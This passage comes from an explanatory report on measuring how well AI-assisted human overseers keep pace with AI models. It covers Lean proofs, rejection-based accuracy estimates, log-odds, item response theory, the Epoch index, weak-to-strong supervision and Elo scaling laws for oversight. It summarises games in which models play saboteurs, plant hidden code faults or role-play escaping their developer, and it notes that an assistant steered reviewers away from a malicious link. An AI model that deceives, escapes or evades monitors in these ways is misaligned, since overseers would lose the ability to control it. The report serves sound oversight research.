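For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this appeals to mathematicians because they no longer have to check the same arguments repeatedly by hand. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code.

Estimates of how many results came with a computer-checked proof vary with what people count. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* gives about a third. The Lean blog Xena found some Lean code in around 45% of the papers, but its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture,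 open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. The computer check therefore doesn't show that the conjecture is true, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem weaker than intended are dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the weaker version.

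An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on a very large number of definitions. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Experts whom Quanta Magazine consulted are nevertheless satisfied with Axiom's work, and the completed proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right. The same project found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, so answer keys checked by experts can contain errors too.

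Human checking of OpenAI's manuscripts has been uneven. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Xena reported that people still hadn't done this or other basic tests systematically, but that there was no reason to expect failures. Prominent results got more attention. One theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a formal statement of only nine lines, built on a standard definition, and somebody has replicated the check. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand three further results released on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

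DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it. They now argue that hundreds of unread manuscripts will exhaust the limited attention this takes. Their objection raises real doubt about whether people can oversee AI mathematics, but it is weaker against using Lean as an answer key, because the answers have to be correct but nobody has to understand why they are. People still have to read the theorem statements, but those are usually far shorter than the proofs.

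A finished formal proof in Lean shows that a theorem is true, so researchers can measure how often overseers wrongly reject true theorems. But a failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, so researchers need formal disproofs or planted errors to measure how often overseers catch false theorems. If overseers are judging the written argument and not just the theorem, even a formal proof isn't enough, because the manuscript may contain a bad step that the Lean version avoids.

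### Experts who can only rule answers out

Specialists can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be certain that a patient's illness doesn't involve the heart but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a method for estimating a model's accuracy from such rejections.

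Each question has $K$ options, each in one specialist's field. For every question, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. If the reply is "yes", they know the correct answer; if it is "no", they have only ruled out one option. Let $q$ be the share of "no" questions on which the model did not choose the ruled-out option.

A model that answers correctly always avoids it. A model that answers wrongly has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of the same $K-1$ at random, so they coincide with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $M$ is the model's accuracy, then

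$$1 - q = \frac{1-M}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$.

The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, and choosing the specialist at random ensures this. If specialists could choose what to reject, they would probably reject the silliest options. The model would avoid those too, so the estimate would be too high.

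Rejections also carry less information than full answers, so matching the precision of a full key takes $1 + (K-2)/M$ times as many. In the example above, that means about 390 rejections in place of 100 full answers. Yin and colleagues reduce the number needed by combining the rejections with any full answers from "yes" replies. They checked the estimator on popular benchmarks and tried it on finance and medical questions as a proof of concept.

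The same rejections can be used to score overseers. If assisted people avoid the ruled-out option on a share $q_A$ of questions and the model avoids it on a share $q_M$, the assisted gap is $(K-1)(q_M - q_A)$, where $K$ is the number of options per question. With four options, a 4-point difference in avoidance means a 12-point gap.

Multiplying by $K-1$ also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If 2% of their rejections rule out the correct answer, the estimate for the 70% model falls to about 66%, three times the drop that the same error rate would cause in a full key. The method requires less of experts than a full key does, but they still need to be right within their own fields. A model that is better at cardiology than the cardiologist will sometimes be marked wrong for a correct answer that the cardiologist rejected.

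### Estimating the errors nobody found

Open-ended work, such as a long report, may have no list of options to rule out and no record of how many errors it contains. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors from those that two reviewers find separately. Ecologists use the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry the mark.

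Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total must be $12 / 0.6 = 20$. In general

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each reviewer found and $m$ is the number they share. Together the two found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different errors, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. An overlap of 5 would have implied 24 errors, and an overlap of 7 about 17.

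Someone still has to confirm that each reported error is real, because false alarms on only one list inflate the estimated total. The method also assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. But real reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The overlap also gives no evidence of errors that no reviewer would ever notice, like the seven omissions that all 11 AI set-ups missed in Litvak's test of peer review.

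Giving both reviewers the same AI assistant makes this much worse. In an invented example, the work again contains 20 errors, and both reviewers accept all 11 that the assistant points out. Each reviewer then independently finds 3 of the remaining 9, with 1 in common.

| | Working separately | Sharing an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 20 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 12 and 10 | 14 and 14 |
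| On both lists | 6 | 12 |
| Found by at least one | 16 | 16 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 16.3 |
| Estimated as missed | 4 | 0.3 |
| Really missed | 4 | 4 |

Each reviewer catches more errors with the assistant, but together they miss as many as before, and the estimate makes it look as if almost no errors remain undiscovered. The reviewers agree often, mostly because of the assistant.

If researchers log which errors the assistant pointed out, they can set those aside and apply the formula to the rest. In this example that gives $3 \times 3 / 1 = 9$, which is correct. This method fails if the assistant also steers both reviewers away from the same places, as GPT-5-mini did when it split a conversation containing a malicious link into sub-questions about gardening. Keeping one reviewer unaided avoids that problem, but that reviewer finds fewer errors.

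## Putting people and models on one scale

Suppose people's accuracy with AI help rises from 80% to 95% while the model's rises from 90% to 98%. The assisted gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, but people go from making twice as many mistakes as the model to making two and a half times as many.

Log-odds capture this second way of looking at it. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

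$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy (log-odds) | 80% (1.39) | 95% (2.94) |
| Model's accuracy (log-odds) | 90% (2.20) | 98% (3.89) |
| Gap in points | 10 | 3 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.95 |

People are catching up with models in percentage points but falling behind in log-odds. The results differ because log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A 3-point lead equals 0.13 in log-odds when the scores are 60% and 63%, but 0.95 when they are 95% and 98%.

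### When to use points and when to use log-odds

Percentage points are the right scale for counting mistakes. If overseers judge 1,000 items, a 10-point gap means they make 100 more mistakes than the model would have, and a 3-point gap means 30 more. The number of extra mistakes matters to anyone deciding whether assisted overseers are good enough for a known stream of work.

Log-odds are better for comparing ability, because scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference in ability to show. Log-odds also give a rough forecast for harder work. If people score only 50% on the next batch of items and the gap in log-odds stays at 0.81, the model will score 69%. If the gap stays at 0.95, the model will score 72%, and the 3-point gap on easy items will become a 22-point gap on hard ones. This forecast assumes that harder items lower everybody's log-odds by the same amount, which may be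 false.

Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near the top of the scale, though. On a 100-item test, one extra mistake lowers the log-odds of an 80% score by 0.06 and those of a 98% score by 0.42. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Errors in the answer key also matter more near the top. If the items in the opening example were yes-or-no questions and the key were wrong at random on just 1% of them, the measured gap would fall from 0.76 to 0.72 instead of rising. A claim that people are falling behind in log-odds at 95% accuracy therefore needs an answer key with almost no errors.

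An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that none of the usual scales has natural intervals. A scale may put test-takers in the right order and still distort the distances between them. On this view, it is much safer to claim that one test-taker is ahead of another than to say by how much.

Some claims about narrowing depend only on the order of the scores. When Jain and colleagues' unaided raters improved while the AI stayed fixed, the new gap lay entirely inside the old one, so it was smaller on any scale that keeps scores in order. Likewise, if assisted overseers start ahead of the model and end up behind it, they have lost ground on any such scale. In the opening example, the same side leads both times and the two gaps (80% to 90%, and 95% to 98%) don't overlap, so whether the gap narrowed depends on the scale.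 This will often happen when people and models are both improving quickly.

### Item response theory

A score in points or log-odds still describes performance on one particular set of items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the test. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, start from its simplest formula:

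$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

Here $s$ is the test-taker's ability and $d$ is the question's difficulty. If $s = d$, the test-taker has a 50% chance of being right. Under this formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are $s - d$, so two test-takers' log-odds differ by the same amount on every question.

The same difference in ability can look very different in points. Let the model's ability be 2 and people's be 1.

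| Difficulty of the questions | Model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 1.5 (hard) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

Switching from the hard questions to the easy ones would shrink the measured gap by 21 points without any change in ability.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so software looks for the values that best predict the record of right and wrong answers. Test-takers don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as their questions overlap enough to link them. This helps when comparing people with models, since a model can answer thousands of questions and a person usually can't.

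Gor and colleagues analyzed 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems together. Most of the players had answered only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. The team therefore also combined players into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and treated each group as a single test-taker, using the majority's answer where several members had attempted the same question. This gives more answers per test-taker, but it mixes groups with individuals.

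The simplest formula assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. If a history question is harder than a science question for one test-taker, it must be harder for all. Gor and colleagues think this is too restrictive for comparing people with AI, so they estimate several abilities for each test-taker.

It also assumes that a weak enough test-taker scores 0%, whereas someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions scores 50%. A common extension adds a floor $c$ for guessing:

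$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

This changes the opening example again. With a floor of 50%, people who scored 80% knew the answer 60% of the time and got half of the rest right by luck. The same correction turns the model's 90% into 80%, and the later scores of 95% and 98% into 90% and 96%. The gap in log-odds is now 0.98 both before and after. The same four scores can therefore show people gaining on the model, falling behind it or keeping pace, depending on the scale and on whether the answers could have been guessed.

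### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended item response theory to people who use AI. They estimated the ability of the AI alone, each person alone, and each person working with the AI, all on a common scale. Their data came from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help.

OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, raised it by 23, after accounting for question difficulty and personal ability. Riedl and Weidmann add that the difference between the two AIs was smaller when people used them than when the AIs worked alone. That implies that replacing the weaker AI with the stronger one moved the assisted gap in the AI's favour, because uplift grew by less than the model's own ability.

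Riedl and Rosas report that two numbers per person, one for ability alone and one for ability with AI, predict scores much better than a single number, with an improvement about five times its standard error. A single number would be enough if AI help raised everyone's ability by the same amount. People who were good at solving problems alone still did best with AI, but weaker solvers gained more. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, was associated with skill at using the AI but did not predict how well people did alone.

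This complicates choosing overseers by testing them without AI, because that test measures only one of the two abilities. It also means uplift measured in one group may not carry over to another with the same unaided accuracy.

Riedl and Rosas report that people with AI improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, by 0.80 on the analysis's scale (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on those the AI could solve, which suggests they were not simply copying. This looks more hopeful than Shi and colleagues' finding that help made people correct fewer of a model's errors.

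The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues' raters received candidate answers or sub-questions, while Riedl and Weidmann's participants worked interactively with the AI. An AI that fails a question alone can get it right in conversation, as sometimes happened in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. So the gain shows that the pair solved problems the AI had failed alone, but it doesn't show that people noticed the AI's mistakes.

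### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar formula to rate AI models. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is useful for only a short time, because once most models score near 100% it can't tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is

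$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Researchers can compare benchmarks by using models that have been tested on more than one of them. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 40% on another, the second must be harder. A new model tested only on the harder benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as an old model tested only on the easier one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

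The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's rating follows from those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed change in accuracy. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but as a model goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Anyone tracking a gap in percentage points would see it change more than twice as much on ARC-AGI.

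The index uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Faults in the benchmarks, including errors in their answer keys, also affect the index.

#### Adding people to the index

Mathematically, a group of people can be one more test-taker. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* added published human scores to Ho and colleagues' data as if each group were a model. The ratings on that paper's original scale were as follows.

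| Test-taker | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 (strongest model in the data) | 2.81 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

The Lab got this sensible-looking order only by leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles. With all 38 included, average people ranked above domain experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI, and experts on difficult science. The method infers difficulty largely from how models perform, so average people's results on common-sense tests raised their rating a lot. They had no scores on the hard science tests that would have lowered it.

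The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single ability with four and requires experts to be at least as good as average people on each. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the ranking of the human groups partly an input to the analysis.

The human data are also very sparse. Most groups had only two to four scores. One "skilled generalist" score on a mathematics benchmark came from a single doctoral student in computer science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts score 81.2% in one source and 69.7% in another. That difference is 0.63 in log-odds, which is most of the 0.81 gap between people and the model at the start of this section's example.

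These ratings describe people answering exam-style questions without AI help, so they don't place an assisted overseer on the scale. To do that, researchers would have to treat people with AI as a separate test-taker and use tasks that involve judging someone else's work. Collecting such data for every new model is expensive. *ChatBench* (2025) offers a possible shortcut, a simulated user that predicts how accurate people will be with AI. Fine-tuning the simulator on part of the data improved its correlation with the real results on other questions by more than 20 points. If the simulator has learned from people using one model, researchers would still need to check it against real people whenever the model changes.

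### The share of the gap recovered

Some researchers report progress as a share of the gap and not as a distance. The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper about whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. The team trained a large model on the small model's labels, which contained mistakes, and compared it with an identical large model trained on correct answers:

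$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

A share of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's performance. On standard language tasks, the share was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest models. On chess puzzles, it fell as the large model grew. It was usually only about 10% for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

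The idea carries over to assisted people if their unaided accuracy takes the place of the small model and the AI's accuracy takes the place of the ceiling:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A - U}{M - U} = \frac{\text{uplift}}{\text{unaided gap}}$$

In the fake-review experiment described earlier, assistance closed 14 points of the 18-point gap between unassisted people and the model, or 78%. At 100%, assisted people match the model, and above 100% they outperform it. Burns and colleagues used a similar measure, but their ceiling was the best the large model could be expected to do with good supervision. Here the ceiling is the model's actual performance, which people can exceed.

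The share of the gap recovered can rise while people fall further behind the model. Suppose overseers' unaided accuracy stays at 60%. If a model scores 70% and overseers with assistance score 65%, they have recovered 50% of the gap and trail by 5 points. If a newer model scores 90% and overseers with assistance score 81%, they have recovered 70% of the gap but trail by 9 points.

It is also meaningless when the unaided gap is small. One experiment by Bowman and colleagues on MMLU exam questions yields three different answers.

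| Scoring | $U$ | $M$ | $A$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, model asked plainly | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% | undefined |
| Individuals, model with the best prompting | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 217% |
| Votes, model with the best prompting | 66.0% | 65.6% | 78.0% | −3,000% |

AI help was clearly useful in every row. The last share is negative only because the unaided panel was already 0.4 points ahead of the model. The share can also be unreliable when the gap is positive but small. An error of 2 points in the uplift changes the share by 10 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by 50 when the gap is 4.

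Researchers who train models have run into the same problem. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the share between supervisors were not very informative, and mainly reported accuracy. A negative share can also mean real failure, and the share alone doesn't distinguish that from the MMLU panel's success. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the large model ended up worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

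One remedy is to measure how far assistance moves people towards expert performance. Individuals with the chatbot covered 55% of the 33-point distance between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% of the 45-point distance on the timed reading questions. These percentages are stable because the distances are large. But they no longer compare people with the model, and calculating them requires experts who outperform it. It is safer to publish uplift and the unaided gap separately, and to add the share of the gap closed only when the gap is many times larger than its margin of error.

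### Elo ratings and games of oversight

All of the scales so far compare people and a model on the same questions. Elo ratings, which were first used in chess, can describe a direct contest between an overseer and the system under review. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

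An overseer whose rating equals the opponent's wins 50% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. This is the simplest formula of item response theory, except that an opponent replaces the question and the units are different. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so the gaps of 0.81 and 0.95 in the opening example would be 141 and 165 points.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one, a group looks for a hidden saboteur. The others involve judging a debate, finding a fault planted in code, and role-playing an AI's attempt to escape from its developer. Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model can be better at catching deception than at practising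 it.

The team then compared these ratings with general ability, $g$. As a measure of general ability it used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It proposed that skill at a game follows a line with three straight parts:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

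Below $g_1$, the model is too weak to play, so small improvements make no difference. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. A simple counting game, which has a perfect strategy, showed all three parts. For the oversight games, the team used a simpler line where the data didn't justify all three parts.

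| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden saboteur | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Fault hidden in code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The slopes show which side benefits more as models improve. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. This may partly reflect the design, since the two debaters oppose each other and their skill can cancel out. In the coding game, opponents gained more than overseers did. Stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect.

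A favourable slope isn't enough if the overseer starts too far behind. In the role-played escape, the line for overseers rises and the line for opponents is almost flat, yet the estimated success rate is the lowest of the four.

#### Where the success rates come from

The figures in the last column are not results of matches between models 400 points apart. They are calculations for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next if all goes well. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

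$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{j} P(\text{overseer wins step } j)$$

and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that made it largest.

Adding steps helps only if the game favours the overseer. In this example, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If overseers and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, and both succeed 6% of the time. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage over opponents of the same general ability, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps then succeed 76% of the time each, and both succeed 58% of the time.

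Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other rates but barely above chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would score 50%. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, so the four rates shouldn't be ranked as if they shared a baseline.

The calculations also extend well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap depend on the team's assumption that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The models were also told to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might play differently. The rates are best read as a demonstration of how to turn a gap in ability into a chance of failure.

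#### The missing human rating

Models played the overseers in all four games, so the results don't show where humans fall on the scale. Chatbot Arena can't show this either, because people only vote in it and don't compete.

People could still earn a rating within a game by playing as overseers against several models with known ratings. Playing with and without AI tools would give each person two ratings, and the difference would be their uplift in Elo points. The gap between their assisted rating and an opponent's would predict how often that opponent beats them when they have the tools. Fifty games against an evenly matched opponent would give a rating with a standard error of about 50 points, and 200 games would reduce it to about 25. Games against much stronger models give less precise ratings because people win fewer of them.

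A single round would show how assisted people compare with today's models. To tell whether they are keeping up, researchers would need the slope of assisted people's rating against the general ability of the models they face. Without AI tools, that slope should be close to zero, because people don't become more able when a developer releases a new model. With tools that run on the new model, the rating may rise, but assisted people keep pace only if it rises at least as fast as the opposing model's. Researchers can't use the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured for this purpose, because the overseers in that study were themselves the improving models.

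## Repeating the measurement as models and people change

A single experiment shows how assisted people compare with one model. To find out whether people are keeping up, researchers have to run the test again when a new model comes out. The result may change because of the model, the tools, the people or the test, so researchers have to design the experiment to distinguish these causes.

### One test over several generations

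Each round needs two sets of questions. Anchor items stay the same every time, so harder questions can't explain a change in people's scores on them. Researchers draw fresh items from current material by the same method, to check whether the result still holds for the work overseers see now. If the task is to find errors in a model's output, the anchors are older outputs with known errors and the fresh items come from the new model. Both sets should contain the same share of faulty items in every round, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

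From the second round on, researchers also need three groups of people: one that works unaided, one that uses the newest assistant, and one that uses the assistant from the first round. Keeping the old assistant takes planning, because developers withdraw old models. Researchers can choose a model they can download, or save copies of the help the first assistant gave. Each group should include both newcomers and people who took part before.

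These invented results are for the anchor items.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Unaided accuracy | 65% | 67% |
| Accuracy with the old assistant | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy with the new assistant | – | 84% |
| Assisted gap (newest assistant) | 5 points | 6 points |

The assisted gap changes by the model's gain minus the gain in assisted accuracy. The group with the old assistant makes it possible to split the second of these into three parts:

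$$\text{change in assisted gap} = \Delta M - \Delta U - \Delta(\text{uplift from old assistant}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change between rounds, and $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ are the second-round accuracies with each assistant. The model gained 10 points. People gained 2 points on their own, 1 point by using the old assistant better, and 6 points from the new assistant, so they fell $10 - 2 - 1 - 6 = 1$ point further behind the model. Without retesting the old assistant in the second round, nobody could tell whether the assistant had improved or people had learned to use it better.

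### What can distort the trend

A model that scores 97% has almost no room to score higher, a problem known as saturation. The gap in percentage points can then shrink from round to round while the gap in log-odds widens. The best remedy is to add new, harder items.

Anchor items can also leak into a new model's training data. A leak raises the model's score and the scores of the people it assists, because the model can give them answers it was trained on. If a leak adds 5 points to the model's accuracy and people accept enough of the leaked answers to gain 3, measured uplift will be 3 points too high and the assisted gap 2 points too wide. If a model improves much more on the anchors than on fresh items of similar difficulty, the anchors have probably leaked.

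Practice raises the scores of people who take the test again, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters. Comparing returning participants with newcomers shows how much of a gain comes from experience with the test. Newcomers also change over the years, because people who use chatbots every day may judge a chatbot's answers differently from people who had never seen one. The trend should include this change because it is a real change in the overseers.

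Loss of skill is hard to notice when people are tested only with the assistant. If unaided accuracy falls from 65% to 61% and assisted accuracy stays at 75%, uplift rises from 10 points to 14. The assistant looks more helpful although it hasn't changed, and the gap between assisted people and the AI stays the same. Only the unaided group's results show that people now depend more on the assistant and would do worse if it failed.

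### How many judgments a trend needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a 2-point change when accuracy is about 80%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a change that isn't real and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of independent judgments they need in each group is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

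where $p$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ the change to detect. The number grows quickly as the change gets smaller. A 5-point change needs only about 1,000 judgments per group.

Uplift is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy, so a change in uplift between two rounds depends on four measured accuracies, each with its own random error. Detecting a 2-point change therefore takes about 12,500 judgments for each one, or 50,000 in total.

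Tracking the assisted gap takes fewer human judgments. Researchers can run the model on the anchor items as often as they like, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from people, and two assisted groups of 6,300 judgments are enough. The result applies only to those items. Generalising to other work requires many different items as well as many judgments.

Real judgments are rarely independent, because some people are better than others. If each person judges $m$ items and the correlation between one person's results is $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 items each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. A group then needs about 21,600 judgments from about 430 people, close to the size of each group in Jain and colleagues' final wave. Retesting the same people reduces the number needed, because differences in ability partly cancel out,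 but it also introduces practice effects.

### When the AI becomes the better party

None of the studies closest to a time series follows this design in full. Riedl and Weidmann's experiment compared two models at one point in time. The stronger AI helped people more than the weaker one did, but people were also further behind the stronger AI. Most other evidence comes from comparing different experiments.

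The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It groups their results by whether the humans or the AI did better alone. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Better alone | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| People | about +0.46 | +0.46 |
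| AI | +0.74 | −0.54 |

The two comparisons in the first row are the same by definition. AI helped people more when it was better than they were, but in those cases people using AI did worse than the AI alone. If a task moves from the first row to the second as models improve, uplift could rise while the team goes from outperforming the AI alone to underperforming it.

This is a reasonable prediction, but the two rows contain different tasks, and nobody followed one task from the first row to the second. Results also differed significantly by year of publication, but this isn't a clean trend either, because researchers studied different tasks and kinds of AI in different years. In more than 95% of the cases, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings apply to augmentation.

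The newer analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues again found more uplift where the AI was stronger alone. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the figures on a schedule. In principle, this could become a running record of how assisted people compare with AI.

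Few of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested the AI alone. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its evidence lags behind current models. Each update changes the mix of tasks, so the average could fall because models have pulled ahead of people or because researchers have started studying harder problems. Comparing experiments that share a task and differ only in the model would separate these explanations, if enough of them existed.

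#### Do people learn to use the AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They went back to the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 tasks, and no feedback on which answers were right. Ten of the papers included feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

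Where people received feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone. Without feedback they scored 0.17 below. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers:

| Studies with AI explanations | Compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback (24 effects) | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
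| Without feedback (148 effects) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations may mainly help people who have seen how often such explanations are wrong. But no study varied feedback experimentally, and there are only 24 effects. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every question but hardly improved.

What people learn also matters. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. This can raise assisted accuracy to the model's level without people correcting any more of its mistakes. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason to include returning participants in every round, since a test with only newcomers may underestimate what experienced overseers can do.

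### Chess after the engines pulled ahead

Chess is the closest we have to a single task tracked through the whole change, from people being stronger than programs to programs being far stronger. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match by four points to two. He went on to promote "advanced chess", in which players consult a program during the game. People call these teams of player and program centaurs.

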